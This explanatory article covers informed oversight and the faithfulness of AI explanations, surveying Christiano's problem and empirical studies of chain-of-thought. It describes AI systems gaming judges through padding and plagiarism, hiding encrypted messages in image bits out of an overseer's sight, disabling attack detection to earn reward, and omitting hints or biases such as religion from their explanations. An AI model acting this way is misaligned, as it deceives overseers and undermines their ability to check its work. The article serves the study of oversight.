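# Informed oversight: training AI systems to explain their decisions so that people can check the reasons

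## Why a smarter overseer can still misjudge an AI's work

Informed oversight is the problem of judging an AI system's output when the system may have information about it that the judge lacks. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and the researcher Paul Christiano set out the problem in a 2016 essay. It matters because much of modern AI training relies on an overseer, which may be a person, a team or another model, to score the system's output. Training then makes high-scoring output more common. One group of proposed solutions trains systems to explain their decisions, so that the overseer can judge the reasons as well as the result. But an explanation might satisfy whoever grades it without reflecting the system's actual reasons, and most research on these proposals concerns how to tell when this happens.

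### How training depends on a judge

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The model turns input words into output words by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, in that they carry the content of the computation but nobody can read them like a sentence. Each activation represents the model's internal state at one layer of the network and one word position in the text.

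The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training then shapes what the model does with that information. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives a reward, a number that is higher for more desirable outputs. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

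Reinforcement learning can make a model more skilled than the people who train it, because they only need to recognise a good answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs someone who can write one. This also makes reinforcement learning depend heavily on how well those people judge answers.

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers often use a judge model to grade another model's output. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. The judge model receives a question, an answer and one criterion, and outputs True or False. The reward is w, a weight the developers set in advance for that criterion, if the output is True, and 0 if it is False. Nothing else about the answer affects the reward, so an answer wrongly marked True gets the same reward as one correctly marked True.

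A judge model can make mistakes even when it has the correct answer. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model compared each response to a factual question with a reference answer, and only a verdict of "correct" earned the reward of 1. The paper warns that a weaker judge model may accept wrong responses that are excessively long, and so teach the trained model to pad its responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model collects reward in a way its developers did not intend. The paper makes this point as a remark on method and does not measure how often it happens, but the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so a wrong response that the judge marks "correct" still earns the reward.

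The natural remedy is a better judge. Christiano's essay starts from the assumption that developers already have one.

### The agent, the overseer and the true value

An agent, A, receives an input x and produces an output y. The overseer, B, looks at both and gives the score B(x, y). The true value, U(x, y), is the score the output should get given all the relevant facts. Training adjusts A so that B(x, y) tends to be high, but the developers want U(x, y) to be high. B is smarter than A. It may be a person supervising a simple system, or a strong model with far more computing time than A had.

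In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that an overseer, B, can in general judge the work of an AI system, A, just because B is more intelligent. They identified this as one of the key assumptions behind "approval-directed" AI, Christiano's proposal for systems that take the actions a human would rate highly. The assumption seems plausible because B can presumably work out whatever A can, and can think about each output for longer than A spent producing it. A schoolteacher, for example, does not normally worry that a ten-year-old's essay contains a flaw too subtle for an adult to notice.

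B can be smarter than A and still not have had every thought that led A to y. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry that Jessica Taylor wrote in the same year, says that B's score must be an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to A, which means that A has no information that would let it predict the direction of B's errors. B may still make mistakes, but if A cannot tell which outputs B will overrate and which it will underrate, A's best guess at the true value of any output is B's score for it. The output with the highest expected score is then also the one with the highest expected value, so training on B's score has the same effect as training on U.

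An overseer, B, can misjudge the work of a less capable AI, A, if A knows even one relevant fact that B doesn't. Suppose an original short story by A would deserve a 6, and B would give it a 6. A lightly reworded copy of a forgotten masterpiece deserves a 0 because the task was to write something original, but B has never read the masterpiece and gives the copy a 9. A produced the copy, so A's computation contained the information B needed to give it a 0. If A maximises B's score, it submits the copy.

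The overseer, B, can be accurate on average and still train the agent badly. If B scores 999 outputs in a thousand correctly but gives the highest score to the one it misjudges, training pushes the agent towards that one. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so the agent can develop a habit of copying obscure sources without any plan to deceive. The problem arises only if some outputs are easier to produce than to judge.

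### Work that is easier to do than to check

Plagiarism is the standard example. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that writes novels after training on a large collection of human ones. The system might be far less intelligent than its human overseer by most measures, but it can still rewrite an existing novel by a simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. A person who compared the two books side by side would see the copying at once. The same problem arises with essays and any other work that is supposed to be original. In a talk on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained that the system needs only one book to copy from, while the overseer may have to search a whole library to find it.

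A real case like this example has since occurred with language models. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts searched for copying in 50 research documents written by AI systems. In 12 of them (24%), the experts found a method that matched existing work piece by piece or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed the finding. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which those authors could not be reached. One proposal used the term "resonance graph" where the source paper had "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in an earlier study had reviewed this proposal for novelty and feasibility without noticing the source.

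Gupta and Pruthi then measured how much the missing source matters. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and asked models to spot the plagiarism under different conditions:

| What the judging model had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 68.5% | 51.3% |
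| The proposal alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Down each column, the model and its intelligence stay the same and only its information changes. GPT-4o probably leads in the bottom row because it wrote the disguised proposals.

The expert half of the study is weaker evidence, because the experts were told to presume plagiarism, and in four cases researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by two points or more. Both models are old, and a current model with a good search tool would presumably do better. Nobody had rewarded the writing systems for getting copied work past a judge. The study therefore supports the claim that disguised copying is hard to detect, but it doesn't show how far training against a fallible judge would encourage such copying.

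A determined overseer could in principle read the whole library. Taylor and colleagues constructed another example, which they admit is less plausible, where such an exhaustive check would not help. System A's task is to draw pictures of cats. The lowest-order bits of a digital image, which encode differences in shade too fine to see, would be random in an honest picture. A can encrypt a message to a third system, C, using C's public key, and replace those bits with the encrypted message. Anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. The encrypted message looks like random bits, and B has the public key but not the private one, so B has no effective way to tell a cat picture that contains a message from one that doesn't.

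B must therefore give both kinds of picture the same score, so A either gets full reward for hiding messages or gets nothing for honest work. This is true however smart B is, as long as it can't break the cipher. One fix would be to make A generate its pictures in a provably random way, for instance from random bits that B supplies. Arbital mentions this kind of fix but says it does not appear to carry over to problems that differ much from this one.

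Arbital's other main example concerns Sudoku. A solves a puzzle, then outputs only some of the filled-in cells. The true value is high if those cells belong to some complete solution, but B cannot tell this from a half-filled grid. B can solve the puzzle independently, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of those B finds will not match A's cells. An ordinary newspaper Sudoku has one solution, which a computer finds at once, so the example needs a very large grid with few starting numbers. An honest agent can easily resolve the problem by handing over the rest of the solution, so that B only has to check that each row, column and box is valid.

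According to a comment on the Arbital entry, these cases differ because the Sudoku case has a short proof that the output is good, while the hidden-message case has only a proof that it is bad. The entry illustrates this difference precisely with two simpler tasks. Both use a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, such as the cryptographic function SHA-256.

In one task, A should output a string that equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x means the digits 111 followed by x. B cannot recognise such a string by looking at it. But A knows x, and if A reveals it, B can check the answer by computing O once. B can therefore withhold all reward until A reveals x, which gives A a strong incentive to do so.

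In the other task, A should output a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x. An honest agent picks a string at random. It has no short proof to give B, because B would have to try every short x to confirm that none produces the string. A dishonest agent picks a short x, computes O(111x) and submits the result. It knows x, which is a short proof that it cheated. If B demands proof that the string is good, the honest agent fails as well as the dishonest one.

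Plagiarism is like the hidden message in that the source text proves an essay was copied, but no document of reasonable length proves it is original. If a short proof can show that work is good, the incentive to score well is enough to make the agent provide it. But if only bad work can be proven bad this way, with no short proof of good work, the overseer needs the agent to supply evidence against itself. As the comment notes, most practical decisions have arguments on both sides, and the hard part is getting the agent to give the arguments against its choice. Christiano proposed training the agent to explain its output to the overseer as well as produce it. Whether this works depends largely on how the explanation is rewarded.

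### Counting queries in the oracle model

Christiano also described a version of the problem simple enough to analyse with arithmetic. A and B both have access to an oracle, O, an idealised black box that takes any string and returns a random-looking string of bits, always the same one for the same input. The only way to learn O's output for a string is to query O with that string. A and B can each make a limited number of queries but have unlimited other computation. B counts as smarter than A if it can make more queries.

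For a given string x, A's task is to find a y such that O(y) begins with x, which B can check with a single query. However, if A obtained y by querying the oracle O on zxx (some string z followed by x twice), the true value of y is 0. Such an answer can still pass B's check, since O(y) may begin with x whether y came from honest guessing or from O(zxx). The rule about zxx is arbitrary, but it represents any defect that comes from how an output was produced and can't be seen in the output itself.

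For example, suppose x is 20 bits long, z is 100 bits long and the oracle's replies are 256 bits long.

- An honest agent guesses a y at random and asks for O(y). The reply begins with x about once in 2²⁰ guesses, or one in a million, so the agent needs around a million queries.
- A cheating agent picks a random z, asks for O(zxx), takes the reply as its candidate y and asks for O(y). It also succeeds about once in a million attempts, at two queries per attempt.
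- An overseer that wants to know whether y was a cheat has to find the z. The oracle's replies have no pattern to exploit, so B can only try one z after another, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, roughly 10³⁰.

Even with a billion times as many queries as the cheating agent used, B can test only about one in 600 trillion of the possible values of z. It will almost certainly find nothing, as it would if the agent had been honest. B should reasonably give full marks to any y that passes the check, so cheating and honest work earn the same reward.

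In this toy version, cheating takes twice as many queries as the honest method, so an agent trying to use fewer queries would have a reason to stay honest. B's score gives it no such reason. With plagiarism, an agent trying to save effort would have a reason to cheat, because copying a book is easier than writing one.

B would have no difficulty if it could read the list of queries that A made. It would search a couple of million lines for a string that ends in x twice. B lacks one particular fact that A had. Arbital considers a general form of this remedy, which is to let B see A's thought process along with the output, so that B can use all the information A used. The objection there is that B would have to understand something about how A works inside. For a neural network, the counterpart of the query list is the record of activations, which are not labeled. It is also hard to say how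 much of that information B would need, or what it would mean for B to know everything A knows.

### Scarce feedback is a different problem

Informed oversight often appears alongside scalable oversight, a term from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the two. Scalable oversight, in the original sense, is the problem of supervising a system efficiently with only a little human feedback, because that feedback is expensive. Informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, which remain difficult to oversee even if feedback is free.

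Unlimited time would solve some of an overseer's problems but not others. Suppose that a doctor can grade an AI system's diagnoses correctly, but needs an hour for each, and training requires a million grades. Unlimited time would solve that problem. It would not help the overseer of the cat pictures, who would give an image the same score after a year of study as on the first day. Plagiarism falls between these cases, because an overseer with enough time and a good enough library would eventually find the source. Many real tasks are probably like plagiarism, in that more effort by the overseer helps, but a given amount of effort achieves far less for the overseer than for the agent.

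Since 2016, researchers have come to use "scalable oversight" more loosely, often applying it to the whole problem of supervising systems more capable than people, including informed oversight. The original distinction between the two terms is still useful for evaluating remedies. For example, a less expensive judge model makes feedback more affordable, but it may still not have the information the agent found.

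### Whether the problem can be avoided

Christiano thought the problem might be unavoidable for anyone who wants to train capable systems safely, because the ways around it make the systems either less capable or less safe.

An overseer could refuse to reward any output whose merits it does not understand. This is safe in itself, but it would give the agent no incentive to use what it had learned about actions that reliably work for reasons that are hard to discover. Christiano suspected that acting on such regularities is a large part of intelligent behaviour. Developers who used a laxer rule would have the stronger system.

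The overseer could instead reward an action if it worked. But the agent may know something about the results that the overseer does not. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that protects a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner concludes that no attack took place. The system would earn the same reward for disabling whatever would have revealed an attack as for stopping the attack.

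Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation does not clearly help either. Even the best imitation of a human overseer may be less capable than a system that reinforcement learning could have produced. Some imitation methods also bring back the original problem. In adversarial training, for example, one network produces answers and a second tries to tell them apart from human answers. The second network is acting as an overseer, so it has to detect what the first is doing. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the second network can judge grammar but not content, the first will learn to write grammatical answers, with no pressure to make them correct.

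These arguments concern incentives and don't establish how often a real system would have private information that is harmful to leave out. A sceptic can fairly say that the cryptographic examples are designed to be hopeless for the overseer, and that an overseer with more computing power than the agent and access to the same training data might catch nearly everything that matters in practice. Christiano granted that access to the data is a reason to think the problem solvable, but he thought the problem remained because an overseer who examines the data may still miss some of the regularities that training has built into the agent.

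Christiano later added a note that informed oversight no longer seemed to be the most serious problem, but the idea has stayed on the agenda of large AI developers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts it as a principle for ruling out misalignment, in which a system produces outputs for reasons its developers would not endorse. The principle requires only that the overseer know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and that the overseer's endorsements be correct. It does not cover harm the system did not foresee, because knowing everything the system knew would not warn the overseer of that harm.

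## What makes an explanation faithful to a decision

An explanation can give an overseer information that the output alone does not contain, but only if it matches what produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches in this way, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many papers on explaining AI systems confused the two properties, and argued that researchers should measure them separately.

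### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation can have either property without the other. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a short text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model answered, with near certainty, that the text leaves this open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish" and asked again, the model put a 94% probability on the answer that the man is outdoors, and its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground.

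That explanation is plausible, but the man was sweeping the ground in both versions. Only the description of the building had changed, so "Because the building is greyish" would have been more faithful, though most readers would have dismissed it as nonsense.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, because the judge's trust in it has legal consequences. An implausible explanation would at least give the judge a reason to question the prediction.

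They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility. So if an overseer rewards the explanations that seem best, training makes explanations more plausible but may not make them more faithful.

Explanations that help people make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would place more trust in the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

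Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so perfect faithfulness is probably unachievable. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input, and asking whether it is high enough for a given use.

The word "reason" can mean either a cause of a decision or a consideration that favours it. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her surname and ignores her heavy debts. A faithful explanation would cite the surname, because it caused the decision, even though the debts are a good reason to reject her. Someone who only wants to know whether the rejection was right can look at the debts, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do with the next applicant needs to know about the surname.

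### Naming the cause, depending on the text, and leaving things out

Researchers who call an explanation unfaithful may mean that it does not name what drove the decision, that the decision did not depend on the written reasoning, or that the explanation is incomplete. An explanation can have one of these faults without the others.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explanatory faithfulness", whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from "causal faithfulness", whether the decision depended on the explanation's text. A decision can depend on a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, because the model writes it while working towards an answer. An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it but may still describe it accurately.

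*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the faults with a model that calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt falsely hints that the sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy that sum into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The written steps make the answer look like the result of the calculation, although it came from the hint. In another case, the model miscalculates the longest side as 16 but uses 13 in the sum and gets the correct total of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would not get 30, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

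Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation must include every factor that was important to the decision, but need not describe every internal computation. They also ask for sound reasoning, though less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In other experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as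 the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the causes in themselves.

Critics disputed how much this shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the researchers could see an effect by comparing many people, whereas each participant had only their own case. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while they work on a task than when someone later asks what caused their behavior. Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings result itself in 2014, arguing that a shopper who looks at the pairs from left to right, and switches to the newest one unless it seems worse, will choose a pair on the right without considering position.

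This research shows that people can give false explanations without intending to deceive, which psychologists call confabulation. It also suggests a useful check: whether someone's account of their own decision is more accurate than an outsider's guess. It is not evidence about language models, because they learned to write explanations from human text and may produce human-sounding ones however they compute their answers.

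### The counterfactual test

Researchers can test whether a factor influenced a model's decision by changing only that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit" as the motive. Suppose a researcher then inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now chooses "to take credit". The inserted word must have changed the decision, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

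Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced this kind of counterfactual test for written explanations in 2023. Among the insertions that changed a model's decision, they counted how many of the explanations mentioned the inserted word. A model can get a perfect score on this test by always repeating its whole input, even though the reader learns nothing about which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) therefore replaced the count with a correlation, so that explanations also have to leave out the words that made no difference.

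The Phi-CCT score, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler version of that correlation. Each test case has two yes-or-no values: whether the factor changed the decision, and whether the explanation mentions the factor. Phi-CCT is the correlation between them across all cases. It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the factors that changed the decision, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. If a is the number of influential factors mentioned, b the influential ones omitted, c the others mentioned and d the others omitted, then

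Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose the factor changed the decision in 50 of 100 cases. The explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 cases, and in 10 of the 50 cases where it had no influence. Then a and d are 40, and b and c are 10. The top of the fraction is 1,600 − 100 = 1,500 and the bottom is 2,500, so the score is 0.6.

The table compares this with other patterns of mentioning, for the same 100 cases:

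| What the explanations mention | Influential factors mentioned | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 influential factors and 10 others | 80% | 0.6 |
| All 50 influential factors and 40 others | 100% | 0.33 |
| Every factor | 100% | 0 |
| A random half of each kind | 50% | 0 |
| No factor | 0% | 0 |

A model that always mentions the factor scores 0, because b and d are then both 0, which makes ad − bc 0. (The denominator is also 0, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but researchers count it as 0.) To score above 0, a model's explanations have to mention influential factors more often than other factors, which requires some information about what influenced the decision.

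The score also depends on the share of factors that were influential, which the explanations don't affect. Inserting a random word rarely changes a decision. In one dataset that Siegel and colleagues used, it changed Qwen2.5-72B's decisions only 1.4% of the time. Suppose that explanations still mention 80% of influential factors and 20% of the others, but only one factor in a hundred is influential. Most of the factors they mention then have no influence, and the score falls from 0.6 to about 0.15. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by building test sets in which half of the factors are influential. On such sets, two small models (Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) scored close to 0 before the researchers trained them to do better.

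### What models leave out when nobody trains them to explain

The early experiments used models that are weak by current standards. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answer in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

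In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its reasoning trace. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the traces had barely improved accuracy, so a model that ignored an inserted mistake may have been answering from the question alone.

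Researchers later tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long traces before they answer. These models mention hints more often than ordinary ones do. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint and found lower rates for reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

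Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the traces from text hints showed the model openly relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% of the traces passed, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost unrelated to its pass rate, although Siegel and colleagues had found that larger models were more faithful on their tests.

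Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost double the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The standard alone can change the rate considerably. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a method that counted any trace referring to the professor gave 97.3%, while one that counted only traces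 in which the opinion supported the answer gave 53.9%. A figure like "25% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the cases were classified.

It also matters which text the overseer reads. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's experiment referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that they were prompted to select an option, not to say what had influenced them. In either case, an overseer who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

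These experiments all rely on planted hints, which are rare in ordinary use. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that already occur in realistic applications. They had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model read a sample of the applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or tone. For each factor, the researchers created pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions consistently in one direction and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

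Every model had at least one such factor. Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income a decisive problem, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often without citing tone.

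These effects are small, between 1.5 and 6 points, so the factor made no difference to most applicants and the explanations they received may have been accurate. But each of the two explanations of the debt ratio would look reasonable on its own, and an overseer would notice the problem only by comparing them. The rewritten applications may also differ in ways that nobody intended. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, and the researchers accept that some flawed ones may have passed.

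xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had far fewer flagged factors than the other models, but this partly reflects how the test counts. Grok often brings up an applicant's background, sometimes only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, even though a model that denies an influence that it does have is giving a false explanation.

### When an omission is not a falsehood

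Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and a short text must omit most of them. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the computation accurately.

Researchers tested three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the reasoning traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those traces with dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so those answers had depended on the written reasoning even though it left out the hint.

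Another of their experiments separates the influence of the hint from that of the trace. The researchers took a trace that a model wrote after seeing a hint, but which didn't mention the hint. They attached this trace to the original question, without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became than with the model's original trace. Any increase must come from the trace. When the hint was the professor's opinion, they found an increase for all three models on every task, so the hint had shaped the trace, which then helped produce the answer.

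This is a good reply to the claim that reasoning traces have no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for an overseer, who sees an argument that affected the answer but not the hint that led the model to make that argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that if an explanation was merely incomplete, other samples should sometimes include the missing factor. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples. The result is more useful for understanding why models omit hints than for deciding how far to rely on what they write, because an overseer who reads one explanation gains nothing from a mention in another.

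### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They prefer this test to planting hints because recent models follow hints less and less often, which leaves little to measure.

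They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in one or two details. A second model, the predictor, saw the first case, the target model's decision on it and the second case, and predicted the target model's decision on the second. It did this once without the target model's explanation of its first decision and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

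(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and the score is one third.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made a similar comparison with human readers as well as judge models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive too. The benefit depended heavily on the topic, with average scores of 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

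A predictor might do better with any sensible explanation, whether or not it reflects how the target model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had made the same decision. Nisbett and Wilson had likewise compared people's explanations with those of outsiders. Models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe its own workings better than other models can. But the other models' explanations scored between 28% and 33%, so around nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply. Some of the small remaining advantage may come from models having access to their own reasoning traces, although the Gemma 3 models, which do not write such traces, also showed it.

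Some explanations made predictions worse. For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Its choices fit a preference for saving women much better than they fit the principle it gave.

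### Whether such tests reach the inner process

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Researchers change a model's input and compare its outputs, which tests whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. A faithful model should pass, but a model that uses different internal processes to produce its answers and its explanations might also pass if those outputs happen to agree.

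Barez and colleagues describe how Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Both methods give 95. A reader who believed the explanation would correctly predict the model's answer to any sum it gets right, but would be wrong about how it adds.

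The disagreement between tests supports the objection. Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely, which should not happen if the tests all measure the same thing. Newer measures have not resolved this. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also found that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that training a model to improve on one measure does not reliably improve it on others. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a standard measure tended to rate traces that concealed a hint's influence as more faithful than genuine ones. Some researchers now report several measures together. For example, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve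 LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) combines the mention of hints with two other measures.

The best reply is that a counterfactual test does show that a certain factor changed the decision, which is a fact about the process. If an explanation reliably names such factors, an overseer can learn from it which changes to the input would have led to a different decision, and this is much of what an overseer wants to know. The results of Mayne and colleagues strengthen the reply. A model's own explanations did better than equally plausible ones from outsiders, which would not have happened if they contained nothing specific to that model.

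Being able to predict a model's decisions from its explanations is probably enough for a loan officer who wants to know whether the model takes religion into account. It is not enough for an overseer who needs to know whether a story is original, because that depends on how the model wrote it. Good results on ordinary tasks also don't show what happens when a model has something to gain from a false explanation, which Mayne and colleagues leave as an open question. Checking these cases requires looking inside the model, for instance by reading its activations, and Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that even this would settle everything. Nobody has established how much computation an answer and its explanation must share for the explanation to count as faithful.

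## Four designs for a system that explains its decisions

The connection between an answer and its explanation depends on which system writes the explanation and what reward, if any, it gets for doing so. The table lists four designs. B is the overseer's score for an output y, as before. The explanation is z, and Info is a score for how much useful information z gives the overseer. Developers choose λ, a positive number that sets how much Info counts.

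| Design | Who explains | What the explainer's reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Readable computation | The system itself, by printing the steps it took | No reward, because programmers write the explaining routine |
| Separate explainer | A second model that reads the first | Info |
| Combined reward | The model that produced y | B + λ·Info, for y and z together |
| Split reward | The model that produced y | Info for z, and B for y |

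### Programs that print their own rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules collected from experts. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism stains Gram-negative in the laboratory and is round (a coccus), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

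In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN turned such rules into explanations. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, and each condition in those rules that it had not yet confirmed became a new goal. If it had no rule for a goal, it asked the doctor. It also kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal, the rules it tried and why any of them failed.

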